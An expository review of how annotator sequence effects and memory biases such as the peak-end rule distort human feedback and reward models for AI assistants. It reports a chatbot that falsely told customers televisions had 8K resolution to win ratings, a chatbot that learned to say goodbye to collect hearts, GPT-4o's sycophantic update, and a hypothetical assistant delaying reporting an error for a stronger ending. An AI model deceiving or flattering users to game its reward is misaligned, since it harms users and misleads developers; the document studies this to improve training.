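Paid annotators judge many items in a row. In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) measured how one judgement affects the next, though not with replies from assistants. In one dataset, online workers scored 100 machine translations in a row on a sliding scale. Individual workers scored a translation 0.18 standard deviations higher after a good translation than after a bad one. Averaging the scores of 15 workers reduced the difference only to 0.12, because they had all seen the translations in the same order and so shared the error. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk worry about this kind of error in RLHF data.

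Among the reliable workers, the carry-over weakened during the session, and in the last third it was about a third as strong as in the first third. Fatigue should have strengthened it. Mathur and colleagues think the workers were still getting used to the scale at the start.

In two tasks with only two possible answers, the effect was reversed, and workers tended to avoid repeating themselves. One task asked whether a sentence followed from another, and the other asked which of two events had happened first. If a worker had a 50% chance of giving an answer after the opposite one, the chance of giving it after the same one was about 46% in the first task and 36% in the second. These figures are for the more accurate workers and adjust for the correct answers. The cause may be a contrast effect, or the gambler's fallacy, in which people expect a run of identical answers to end. These tasks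 are closer to side-by-side choices than translation scoring is. A rater who has picked the left-hand reply five times in a row may start to feel that the right-hand one is due.

Unlike thumbs or single scores, comparisons have some protection from the influence of earlier replies. If a very bad pair makes both of the next replies look better by the same amount, the difference between them doesn't change, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only that difference.

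Judgements can also drift over a session. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024) analysed labels from 908 people who each judged up to 50 tweets in random order. Annotators were 2.8 percentage points less likely to label the fiftieth tweet hateful than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to label it offensive. Beck and colleagues suspect fatigue or boredom but could not test the cause. An annotator quoted in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) describes something more like a contrast effect. After a run of highly subjective texts, this person felt more sensitive to objectivity and gave the next texts lower subjectivity scores.

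The answer to one question about an item can affect the answer to another. Beck and colleagues describe earlier work in which moving two questions about a tweet from one screen to two changed the labelling rates by five to seven points. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) notes that the order of the questions also mattered. Wang and colleagues' annotators scored each reply on several scales before choosing between them, and their choices correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores. Part of that correlation may come from annotators making their choices match the scores they had just given.

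### Identical text, different scores

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many of the judgements used in RLHF don't reflect stable preferences. Their evidence comes from two datasets that are easy to confuse.

The first is PRISM, in which 1,500 people rated models' replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". (Kirk and colleagues later recruited their participants from this group.) One person wrote "Hello" on three occasions, got the same short greeting back, and scored it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another scored the same accurate answer about burying a geocache 89 one time and 15 another. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 such cases, in which the request, reply and model were all the same, and the scores differed by 35 points on average. But they had selected only cases with a gap of at least 15 points, so their sample shows that large swings happen but not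 how often.

Among 683 pairs of near-identical requests rated by the same person, 136 (20%) had a rating gap of at least 15 points. Only 65 of those 136 pairs had identical replies. In the others, the person may have liked one reply better. Even identical replies weren't always judged against the same alternatives, because PRISM participants rated up to four competing replies together. A plain greeting may look duller beside a warmer one than beside three others like it.

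Both headline figures come from the second dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), which contains no assistant replies. In it, 100 people rated the same 150 requests to an AI system from 0 (benign) to 100 (extremely harmful). Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points.

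The data in their appendix support smaller effects. The 13.2 points are the gap between the average ratings of the more consistent half of the annotators and the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would move the overall mean by only half that, about 6.6 points. To count reversals, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took the majority verdict. Compared with draws from everyone, the verdict changed for 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%) when they drew only from the consistent half, and for 11 when they drew only from the inconsistent half. The headline figure probably comes from adding the two counts, which gives 28 requests, or 18.7%.

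Their measure of inconsistency for this dataset is also debatable. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across randomly chosen requests. Nobody rated the same request twice. Li, Mire and their co-workers wrote the requests to vary in severity, so a careful annotator who rated mild and severe requests within a theme differently could count as inconsistent.

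Even if the instability is as common as Ghafouri and colleagues believe, it wouldn't show that memory is biased. Inattention, a vague question, a different set of competing replies or a slip on the slider could all produce different scores for the same text. People can also disagree with themselves without any delay. Kirk and colleagues' participants scored and ranked the same four conversations in one sitting, and the two methods agreed on the favourite in only 68.8% of trials.

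A memory bias would leave a more specific pattern, in which each score depended on the items before it. The greeting might get 10 after an impressive reply and 100 after a useless one. Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent annotators were more lenient about harm, which is a systematic difference between people, but they did not test whether scores depended on the preceding items.

A bias can also be consistent. Someone who always gives too much weight to an answer's opening lines will give the same answer the same distorted score every time, so filtering out inconsistent annotators would not remove that person's ratings.

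## Feedback given days or weeks later

A user surveyed a week after a conversation has forgotten much of what the assistant wrote, which can introduce errors into their feedback, but they may have learned whether its advice worked. Someone who asked how to appeal against a parking fine can judge the answer better once the council has replied, even if they can't recall a sentence of it.

As users forget the details of a conversation, they probably fill the gaps with their general beliefs about the product. Psychologists have studied this shift with moods and relationships. Research on assistants has focused on how people's ratings change when they learn the outcome, and in the two main studies the ratings often fell.

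### A month of happiness, remembered

In experience sampling, people report how they feel at random moments in their daily lives. Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, used this method to test the peak-end rule over four weeks. Across four samples from Germany and Poland, 1,889 people rated their happiness from 1 to 6 several times a day, producing 131,575 momentary ratings.

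Afterwards, everyone said how happy they were in general. In three of the samples, participants also answered one of two narrower questions, which the researchers assigned at random. One asked how happy they had felt over the past four weeks, and the other asked them to estimate their average answer during the study. A regression gave each part of the month these weights:

| Question | Average of all moments | Happiest moment | Last moment |
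|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness in general | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Happiness over the past four weeks | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Average answer during the study | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The average was by far the strongest predictor of answers to all three questions. The happiest moment and the last moment both had a reliable effect on answers to the general question, but only the last moment affected answers about the past four weeks, and neither affected estimates of the average answer. Even for the general question, adding these two moments raised the explained variation only from 45.7% to 48.1%.

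Whole weeks counted for more than single moments. The last week had a weight of 0.20 in answers about the past four weeks, and the happiest week had a weight of 0.21 in estimates of the average answer. This is partly because one week supplies about a quarter of the month's ratings and is hard to separate from the average. It also makes sense for people to treat a good week as better evidence about a month than a good minute. If users of an assistant do the same, a good final week might affect their answers to a monthly survey, but one brilliant reply will have little effect.

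Participants also remembered being both happier and more anxious than their momentary ratings indicated. They overestimated their happiness by about a third of a standard deviation with either of the narrower questions. They overestimated their anxiety by 1.20 standard deviations when asked about the past four weeks and by 0.67 when asked for their average answer. Because the errors went in both directions, making the month seem better in one respect and worse in another, a developer couldn't correct for them by assuming that people look back too fondly.

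Scharbert and colleagues point out that giving extra weight to the end of a period may be a reasonable inference, because recent experience shows how a person's life is developing. The same could apply to an assistant that its developer updates every few weeks. A user who bases a monthly rating on the last few days may describe the current version quite accurately, but the rating would be misleading if the developer attached it to conversations from the start of the month.

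### From remembered moments to general beliefs

Psychologists distinguish episodic memory, which holds particular events, from semantic memory, which holds general knowledge. In *Hedonic Evaluation over Short and Long Retention Intervals*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2013) tested how the balance between the two changes with delay. In their two experiments, people based their evaluations on an event's peak and end only when the delay was short. After a long delay, they drew on general knowledge as well as what they remembered of the event. Geng and colleagues think the boundary probably lies between three and seven weeks.

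That boundary is approximate. In the virtual-reality film study by Strijbosch and colleagues, the average had already become a better predictor than the best moment after about a week. In research on holidays that Li and colleagues review, the average predicted remembered happiness best both immediately and a month later, so there was little peak-end effect for the delay to weaken.

General beliefs can also distort a late rating, so it isn't necessarily more accurate just because peaks and endings count for less. *Recalling Experiences* (Zygar-Hoffmann and Schönbrodt, 2020) reports two studies in which 130 and 510 people rated their romantic relationship five times a day, for two weeks in one study and four in the other, and then looked back. They remembered more annoyance with their partner than they had reported at the time. The size of the bias depended most on how satisfied they were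 with the relationship when they looked back.

People's feelings about a partner are much stronger than their feelings about software, but the same process could affect a survey about an assistant. A user who has grown fond of the assistant may forgive a poor conversation from last month, while a user who lost a file yesterday may mark down a good conversation. The developer's data would then record the user's present attitude as a judgement of an old conversation.

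General beliefs may also preserve the influence of peaks and endings instead of replacing it. Scharbert and colleagues considered the accessibility model, a theory that people answer broad questions from their self-image and narrow ones from remembered events. It predicts the weakest peak and end effects for the question about happiness in general, but that question produced the most consistent ones. Perhaps people had formed their self-image partly from their best and latest moments. Similarly, a disastrous session could leave a user with a low opinion of an assistant long after they had forgotten what went wrong.

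It is also unclear whether delay makes a bad conversation seem better or worse. PsyPost's *New study finds that nostalgic memories become more bittersweet over time* describes experiments in which memories of ordinary events lost some of their negative feeling, a pattern called the fading affect bias. Yet the couples remembered too much annoyance, and Scharbert and colleagues' participants too much anxiety. These findings may be compatible, because how unpleasant a memory feels today can differ from how unpleasant people think the event was.

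### Films, hotels and restaurants

Recommendation systems have long relied on delayed ratings. On MovieLens, a film site whose data researchers often use, about half of users enter all their ratings in a single day, so many must be rating films they saw months or years earlier. *Remembering the stars?* (Bollen, Graus and Willemsen, 2012) found that such ratings drift as the time since viewing increases. Four stars given a day after seeing a film may therefore mean something different from four stars given years later.

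Whether ratings drift up or down over time seems to depend on the product. *The Impact of Temporal Distance on Online Ratings* (2026), which combines 753,806 hotel reviews with a randomised experiment, reports that memory bias raises ratings and that its influence follows a U-shape over time. For restaurants, *"When you write review" matters* reports that ratings are lower after longer delays and that other people's earlier ratings have more influence on reviewers who wait. Users of an assistant also hear what friends and journalists think of it, and might rely more on those opinions as their own memories fade.

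The non-response bias that affects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could also cause some of this drift. The American Marketing Association's *Asking for Customer Reviews at the Right Time* (2023) notes that people become less likely to write a review as time passes and their memory fades. If people forget mild experiences sooner than extreme ones, late reviews will come mostly from delighted and furious customers. Developers who compare immediate ratings with later ones should therefore include only ratings from people who gave both.

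### Returning to an answer two days later

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* compared two ratings from the same people. Its browser extension asked users to rate their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini on certain topics, such as shopping, travel and homework. If a user later opened an email on the same topic with similar wording, such as a booking confirmation after a chat about a trip, the extension asked for a second rating, because the email suggested that the user might have acted on the advice.

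Eight people used the extension for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, and participants rated 71 of them twice, with an average of 44 hours between the two ratings. Most revisions were unfavourable:

| Quality | Ratings that changed | Lower | Higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 54 | 36 | 18 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 40 | 32 | 8 | 0.045 |
| Clarity | 29 | 29 | 0 | 0.068 |
| Accuracy | 23 | 20 | 3 | above 0.1 |
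| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0.083 |

The p-value for clarity, 0.068, is exactly what the Wilcoxon signed-rank test gives when four people all shift in the same direction. If the 29 changes in clarity were independent, the probability of them all going the same way by chance would be far smaller, about 1 in 270 million. The researchers therefore probably compared one average per participant, and only four of the eight may have changed their minds about clarity at all, so the 71 pairs of ratings are much weaker evidence than they seem.

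In interviews, participants gave some reasons for their revisions. One had confidently emailed colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that the policy no longer existed. Another read several papers after discussing a school project and raised the ratings for relevance and accuracy. Both based their later judgement on information they didn't have the first time, which is a good reason to prefer it.

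Forgetting probably explains little of the change, because the second request included the original question and answer. Other explanations are harder to rule out. Repeated survey questions about flattering replies made one participant more critical of them. If most first ratings were near the top of the five-point scale, even random changes of mind would mostly have lowered them. The researchers also acknowledge that they can't fully separate better judgement from changed expectations or hindsight bias, the tendency to believe that a known outcome was obvious all along.

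The study also missed many outcomes. An email about a hotel doesn't prove that the user booked it, and a failed recipe may never produce an email. Homework accounted for 69% of the recorded conversations. The result is best read as showing that people do revise their ratings of assistants within two days, with weak evidence that they revise them downwards.

### Feedback after the outcome

If ratings change once people know the outcome, training on the informed ratings should produce a different assistant. Liang, Hu and colleagues tested this in *RLHS* (2025) with chatbots that advised customers in a simulated shop. Each customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and a choice of three products. The chatbot could see the products' features, but the customer had to ask about them.

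A larger language model played the customer and judged which of two interactions was better. In one version of the training, it judged immediately after deciding what to buy. In the other, which Liang and colleagues call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, it first received information about what happened next, such as whether the product met the requirement. They collected 11,000 comparisons for each kind of advice they studied, including advice on products, restaurants and university courses.

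Liang and colleagues scored the customer's real benefit at −1 for buying an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. A suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with the cheapest suitable one. Training on immediate feedback steadily raised satisfaction while pushing the real benefit below zero. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback falsely told a customer that two of three televisions had 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on hindsight feedback correctly said that none did.

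Liang and colleagues argue that an immediate rating depends on what the user expects to happen, which the assistant's own words influence. An assistant can therefore earn a better rating by making the user too optimistic. This stops working if the user sees the outcome before rating. They also argue that even imperfect simulated outcomes should help, as long as their errors don't depend on what the assistant told the user.

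They then tested the two trained chatbots on 200 people, 100 per chatbot. Participants decided whether to buy, rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the service again. Those who had bought something could then return it, as a measure of regret.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
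| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

Before the outcome, people were almost equally satisfied with both chatbots, so a developer who collected only immediate ratings would have seen no reason to prefer the honest one. Afterwards, they rated the honest chatbot more than a point higher. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, customers' first ratings did not correlate significantly with how much they benefited.

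This is strong evidence that informed feedback can be better than immediate feedback, but we can learn little from it about surveys sent weeks later. Participants learned the outcome in the same session, when they still remembered the conversation. A language model produced the comparisons used for training, so human forgetting couldn't have affected them either. The chatbots were also small by current standards, and participants received replies generated in advance.

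Outcomes are also a weaker guide to the quality of advice outside a simulated shop. A chatbot that has the specifications of a television should correctly state whether the television has 8K resolution. But an assistant might sensibly recommend the most reliable train of the day, and that train might still break down. A passenger who then rates the advice poorly is being unfair to the assistant, even though they know how the trip turned out.

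### Whose idea was it?

A user who rates an assistant's help from memory has to remember what the assistant contributed. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 184 people in the UK and the US. Participants came up with 40 short ideas for solving problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, and then wrote a sentence about each. A chatbot helped with half of the ideas and half of the sentences, so that participants had help with both, only the idea, only the sentence, or neither.

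About six days later, participants saw the sentences again, mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether the idea had been their own or had come with the chatbot's help, and answered the same question about the wording. Fewer than 10% had guessed that the second session would test their memory of the first.

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
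|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Chatbot | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% | 89.2% |

With only two possible answers, guessing would have been right half the time, so the 37.7% means that people who had put a chatbot's idea into their own words usually remembered the idea as their own. The reverse mistake was also common when the chatbot had written up a participant's idea. Many participants said they had looked for clues in the writing style, which would explain both errors, because style can identify the writer of a sentence but not the source of the idea.

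Participants didn't notice how unreliable their memories were. For ideas they had taken from the chatbot and written up themselves, their average confidence was 80 out of 100, compared with 85 for work they had done alone. In those mixed cases, they were no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. They also thought they had worked on 39% of the new sentences about familiar problems, although each of these contained a distinctive name.

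These errors could make ratings in a delayed survey too low or too high. A user who rewrote the assistant's plan for a presentation may later remember the plan as their own and give the assistant too little credit. If the plan was bad, they may blame themselves instead of the assistant. Asking users how confident they are would do little to identify the affected ratings.

Zindulka and colleagues tested whether people remembered who contributed what, not how good the contributions were. Someone can forget where an idea came from and still remember accurately that the session was useful. Their participants could also see the finished sentences, whereas a user answering a survey may have nothing to remind them of the session. An earlier study they cite found that people who wrote essays with a language model recalled less of their own text than other writers did, but its sample was small.

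### Two gaps in one number

A delayed rating can differ from an immediate one because the rater has learned how the advice turned out, and because they remember the conversation less clearly. Knowing the outcome usually improves a rating, while fading memory can distort it, but a single delayed survey records only their combined effect.

Suppose three users each give a conversation 8 out of 10 when it ends and 5 a month later (invented figures):

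| User | First rating | Effect of the outcome | Effect of memory | Later rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | −3 | 0 | 5 |
| Ben | 8 | 0 | −3 | 5 |
| Chloe | 8 | −5 | +2 | 5 |

Ana, Ben and Chloe each rate an assistant's advice 8 at first and 5 later, so a developer can't tell from the ratings alone which ones to trust. Ana found out that the advice she got was poor, so the developer should train on her later rating. The advice Ben got worked as well as he had expected, but he now remembers mainly a tedious ending, so his first rating is better. Neither of Chloe's ratings is right, because the advice she got failed badly and her memory of a pleasant chat has raised her later rating. With the transcript in front of her, she would give it a 3.

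Surveying more people wouldn't solve this, because the average change would still be the sum of two unknown effects. An unchanged rating doesn't rule out either effect. If learning of a bad outcome lowers a rating by two points and fond memories raise it by two, the user will give the same score twice.

The effects of knowing the outcome and relying on memory may interact. A user who learns that an answer was wrong may remember it as having sounded doubtful, although it seemed convincing at the time. Knowing the outcome would then have a larger effect on people who rely on memory than on people who can reread the conversation.

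The existing studies avoid the problem by holding either memory or new information nearly constant. The browser extension displayed the old answer again, and Liang and colleagues revealed the outcome within minutes, so both mainly measured the effect of new information. Scharbert and colleagues asked about moods, which have no later outcome to discover, so their results mainly concern memory. No published study appears to have measured both effects in ratings of the same conversations with an assistant. That would require some users to rate from memory and others after rereading the transcript, and some to rate before they knew the outcome and others after.

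## From biased ratings to a biased assistant

A distorted rating affects an assistant only if the distortion survives both fitting the reward model and training the assistant to score well on it. If raters judge whole conversations and tend to overweight the same turns, the mathematics of both steps implies that the reward model will overweight those turns too and that training will favour them. Nobody appears to have demonstrated this with human memory and a real assistant. Much of the human feedback used in training consists of ratings of single replies, which can't pass on an uneven weighting of turns in this way.

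### How turn weights enter the reward model

Suppose each turn of a conversation has a quality q, and the rater's overall impression U is a weighted sum of those qualities:

U = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + wₙqₙ

The turn weights are w₁ to wₙ. A rater who averages gives each turn a weight of 1/n. A rater who follows the peak-end rule gives 1/2 each to the peak and the last turn, or the full weight to the last turn if it is also the peak.

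The Bradley-Terry formula converts the difference U(A) − U(B) into the probability that the rater prefers conversation A to conversation B. The reward model has to match that probability using its own scores, r(A) and r(B). Each probability corresponds to exactly one difference in scores, so a perfect match requires r(A) − r(B) = U(A) − U(B). If that holds for every pair, r equals U plus a constant that has no effect on the probabilities. The reward model then weights turns as the raters do, even though its only information about turns was the text.

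In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use the same reasoning to explain why assistants agree with users' false beliefs. With unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, the fitted scores reproduce whatever the population of raters prefers, including any preference for agreement. With limited data, a real reward model would recover the weights only approximately. When raters follow different rules, a single Bradley-Terry formula also doesn't fit them exactly, so the fitted scores are a compromise between them.

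### Two conversations, opposite verdicts

In this example, two conversations each have six turns, and each turn has a quality score on a scale where 5 is neutral. Conversation A scores 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 and 5, so it is good until the last turn, which is neutral. Conversation B scores 4, 4, 4, 8, 4 and 8, so it is slightly poor except for the fourth and last turns, which are impressive.

| How raters judge | Score of A | Score of B | How often B wins |
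|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 6.67 | 5.33 | 21% |
| 70% average, 30% peak-end | 6.47 | 6.13 | 42% |
| Peak-end rule | 6 | 8 | 88% |

Raters who average mostly prefer A, and a reward model fitted to their choices would score A higher by 1.33. Peak-end raters mostly prefer B, and their reward model would score B higher by 2. The percentages are calculated with one point of quality equal to one unit of Bradley-Terry score. If raters were only half as sensitive to quality, B would win 34% of the time with raters who average and 73% with peak-end raters, so the two groups would still mostly disagree about which is better.

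The middle row is probably the most realistic, since its weights are close to the ratio Schäfer and colleagues found for listeners' memories of songs. These raters would still favour A, but the reward model's preference for it would shrink from 1.33 to 0.33. A rater who gave 40% of the weight to the peak-end score would be indifferent between the two conversations.

B may still be the right choice. If its last turn solved the user's problem, raters might still prefer it after rereading both transcripts, and a higher score from the reward model would be correct.

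### More raters, same bias

When peak-end raters compare A and B 100 times, the standard error of B's win rate is about 3 percentage points. With 10,000 comparisons, it is about 0.3 points. As comparisons are added, the estimate converges on 88%, not on the 21% that averaging would give.

Adding raters who average changes the reward model's scores. If half the raters average and half follow the peak-end rule, B wins about 54% of the time, and the reward model scores it slightly higher than A. A scores higher until about 43% of the raters follow the peak-end rule.

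Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk express the overall preference in this kind of mixture as p₀ + fδ. Here p₀ is the preference without the bias, f is the share of ratings the bias affects, and δ is how far it shifts them. In the half-and-half example, p₀ is 21%, f is 50% and δ is 67 percentage points.

They developed the formula for stress. They hypothesize that annotators under sustained strain may come to prefer replies that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. They add that people who work for the same company on the same material may shift together. They calculate that if 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, their ratings carry only as much information as ratings from about 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the estimate less precise but doesn't change the average shift, fδ, which remains even if every rater works alone.

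The paper offers an audit plan and five predictions, but no results. One prediction is that annotators' preference for validating replies will grow with the amount of distressing content they have seen. Testing that would require developers' private records. Another, which outsiders could test, is that affected models will offer extra validation when users write about grief or crisis but not when they ask neutral questions. Most of the evidence for strain comes from content moderators, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that there is little from people who rank assistants' replies. The paper is useful here for its arithmetic. A habit of memory that most people share would have a high f, but nobody has measured its δ for conversations with an assistant.

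### What training would reward

Suppose training can improve one turn of a six-turn conversation by one point. The effect on the score depends on which turn improves:

| Turn that improves | Rise in the average | Rise in the peak-end score |
|---|---|---|
| Last turn | 1/6 | At least 1/2 |
| Best turn, if it is the peak | 1/6 | At least 1/2 |
| Ordinary middle turn | 1/6 | 0 |

Improving the last turn by one point raises the peak-end score by at least half a point, and by a full point if that turn is also the peak. The same improvement raises the average by less as conversations get longer. In a conversation of 40 turns, it adds only 1/40 of a point.

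Training then magnifies differences in score. In the idealised version that Shapira and colleagues analyse, the trained model's probability of producing a reply is proportional to:

(probability before training) × exp(βr)

The reward model's score is r, and β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. The same formula can apply to whole conversations. Suppose the starting model produces conversations like A and B equally often. With peak-end scores and a β of 1, B would make up 88% of the two after training, and with a β of 2 it would make up 98%. With average scores, B's share would fall to 21% and then to 6.5%. Even the half-and-half dataset, in which B barely wins, would raise B's share to about 86% if β were 10. (These values of β are illustrative.)

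Shapira and colleagues tested whether this effect increases or decreases agreement with false beliefs. For questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer, they had reward models score 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The replies that agreed scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies grew, agreement increased on the questions where it had scored higher and decreased on the others.

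The corresponding prediction for memory biases is that an assistant trained on peak-end judgements of whole conversations would learn to favour strong endings and showy moments. It might close with a polished summary of mediocre work, or include one dazzling suggestion among careless ones. If duration neglect also affected the ratings, the assistant would face little penalty for taking twenty turns over a job that needed five. No published experiment appears to have tested these predictions.

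Training wouldn't necessarily make the middle of the conversation worse. If a turn doesn't affect the rating, there is no training pressure to change it, and the penalty for drifting from the starting model helps to keep it as it was. Harm is more likely when the assistant can improve the ending by making an earlier turn worse. For example, an assistant that notices a spreadsheet error on turn 3 can report it immediately or save it for a more impressive finish on turn 12. Peak-end scores would favour the delay, although the user might spend nine turns building on the error.

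The rule would also have the benefit that serious mistakes would count more heavily. Deleting a file, for example, can be the most intense moment of a conversation, so it would lower a peak-end score far more than it would lower an average.

An assistant also usually can't tell which turn will be the last, because the user decides when to stop. If every turn were equally likely to be the last, extra weight on the ending would encourage better replies throughout. The prediction therefore applies mainly to endings that the assistant can recognise, such as a reply to "thanks", or that it controls, such as a coding agent's final report. An assistant might also learn to bring about the ending.

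### An assistant that learned to say goodbye

Something similar happened at Meta, although the cause was when people clicked rather than what they remembered. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's replies would get a heart. Users gave hearts to about 0.1% of replies, often when ending a conversation on a friendly note. Replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one.

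The researchers trained three versions of the chatbot with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on the predicted hearts. They then compared the versions in a live test, with at least a million prompts for each:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them. In some conversations, the version with the larger weight repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. That version's helpfulness score fell by 16%, compared with 4% for the other version trained on hearts.

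The hearts were reactions to single replies on screen, so the experiment provides no evidence about how people remember conversations. It does show that when positive feedback clusters at endings, training can produce more endings. If raters gave the last turn too much weight when judging whole conversations, their ratings could have a similar effect, but only if the assistant could influence how the conversation ended.

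### Why single replies don't carry turn weights

Two replies to the same message have the same conversation behind them. When a rater compares them, every earlier turn contributes equally to both impressions and cancels out:

U(A) − U(B) = wₙ × (qₙ(A) − qₙ(B))

Only the weight of the last turn remains, and it multiplies every difference in quality by the same amount. The reward model learns which replies are better, and perhaps exaggerates how much better they are. It learns nothing about whether turn 3 matters more than turn 9. (Under the peak-end rule the cancellation can be incomplete, because a very good or very bad final reply may itself become the peak.)

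According to *MUSIC* (2025), which develops reward models for long conversations, the conversation pairs in existing datasets often differ only in the final turn. A model therefore can't necessarily learn turn weights from a multi-turn dataset. It can learn them only if raters compare conversations that differ in several places or score conversations as a whole. Ratings of single replies can still reflect other effects of memory, such as a bad mood left over from earlier turns.

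### What is public about training on whole conversations

No large developer appears to have published a method that trains a current assistant on people's overall ratings of whole conversations. Researchers have published several related methods since the start of 2025, but most replace the human rater with a simulated user or the score with written feedback.

*CollabLLM* (2025) scores each reply by simulating how the rest of the conversation might go. A clarifying question can then earn credit for the better answer it leads to. Lang and colleagues compared complete conversations for the same reason. *MUSIC* takes the opening turns of real conversations and generates new pairs that differ over several turns.

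In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues at Tencent (2025) trained a small language model to comfort people. A simulated user updated an emotion score, on a scale of 0 to 100, after every reply. The final score became the reward for the whole dialogue of up to ten turns. Training raised the model's result on a test of emotional support from 13.3 to 79.2.

By design, this reward depends only on the user's end state. A simulated user who sinks to 20 halfway through and recovers to 90 produces the same reward as one who climbs steadily to 90. Earlier replies matter only if they affect the final score. Ignoring temporary distress may be reasonable for emotional support, where the aim is for the person to feel better afterwards. The design also shows that developers can build unequal turn weights into training without involving human memory.

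*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) takes the opposite approach, using a simulated user that rates every reply as it arrives. The researchers trained these simulators on logs of real people talking to language models, then used the ratings as rewards to train an assistant over several turns. Like momentary ratings, these should avoid the problem of looking back. But a simulator trained on real users could also learn their habits of judgement, including any tendency to rate a reply lower because the previous one was bad.

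Other methods learn from what users write or do. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) trains models on users' conversation histories and their comments on replies. The experiments used a fixed set of conversations, but the researchers would like a deployed model to learn continually from its users. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, already does something close to this by converting users' interactions with the current model into reward signals, and it can produce an updated model every five hours. These signals could reflect a user's memory of a session if they included, for example, a decision to abandon it, but Cursor's description doesn't establish that they do.

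Anthropic states that the chat and coding data it may use to improve its models include the entire related conversation. The earlier turns are therefore available for training, but no one has necessarily rated them as a whole. Anthropic also surveys users about their Claude Code sessions. It excludes this survey from training and stores only the rating unless the user separately agrees to share the transcript. A reward model couldn't learn from the rating alone which turns had mattered.

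### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of user feedback changing a deployed assistant is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

Along with the reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, OpenAI had added fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's stored information about users. Each change looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy then and decided to trust the users' response.

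Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a more definite account in their *New York Times* article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that OpenAI's teams concluded the problem was too much weight on exchanges that users had liked, and that the company chose this version from a handful of candidates partly because users were more likely to return to it each day.

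Both accounts support the conclusion that thumbs data can help change the behaviour of a widely used assistant, but neither separates the effect of the thumbs data from the effects of the other changes. The episode also does not show a memory bias, because users rated replies that were in front of them. Showing a memory bias would require evidence that ratings depended on where in a conversation the flattery came, and OpenAI has published no such analysis.

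### Where memory could still get in

Live tests and satisfaction surveys could let memory influence an assistant even if developers train it only on single replies. A user who opens ChatGPT again on Tuesday does so partly because of what they remember from Monday. In the colonoscopy trial, a gentler ending made patients slightly more likely to come back, and a similar effect could influence which version of an assistant wins a test that measures daily return visits. This is an inference, since people also return out of habit or because the assistant is useful.

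OpenAI has moved further towards measures of this kind. After withdrawing the update, it planned to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. In August, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) reported that the company had changed how it uses feedback and was improving how it measures long-term usefulness. The company also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. These measures may catch flattery that pleases users only briefly, but they leave more time for memory to affect the result.

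Choosing between finished versions of an assistant affects its behavior much less than training on a reward model, which can score millions of replies. If five versions differ at random on some measure, the best will on average be about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing that version would favor a habit such as ending with a flourish only to the extent that the habit correlates with the measure. But even a weak preference could add up if the choice is repeated over many updates.

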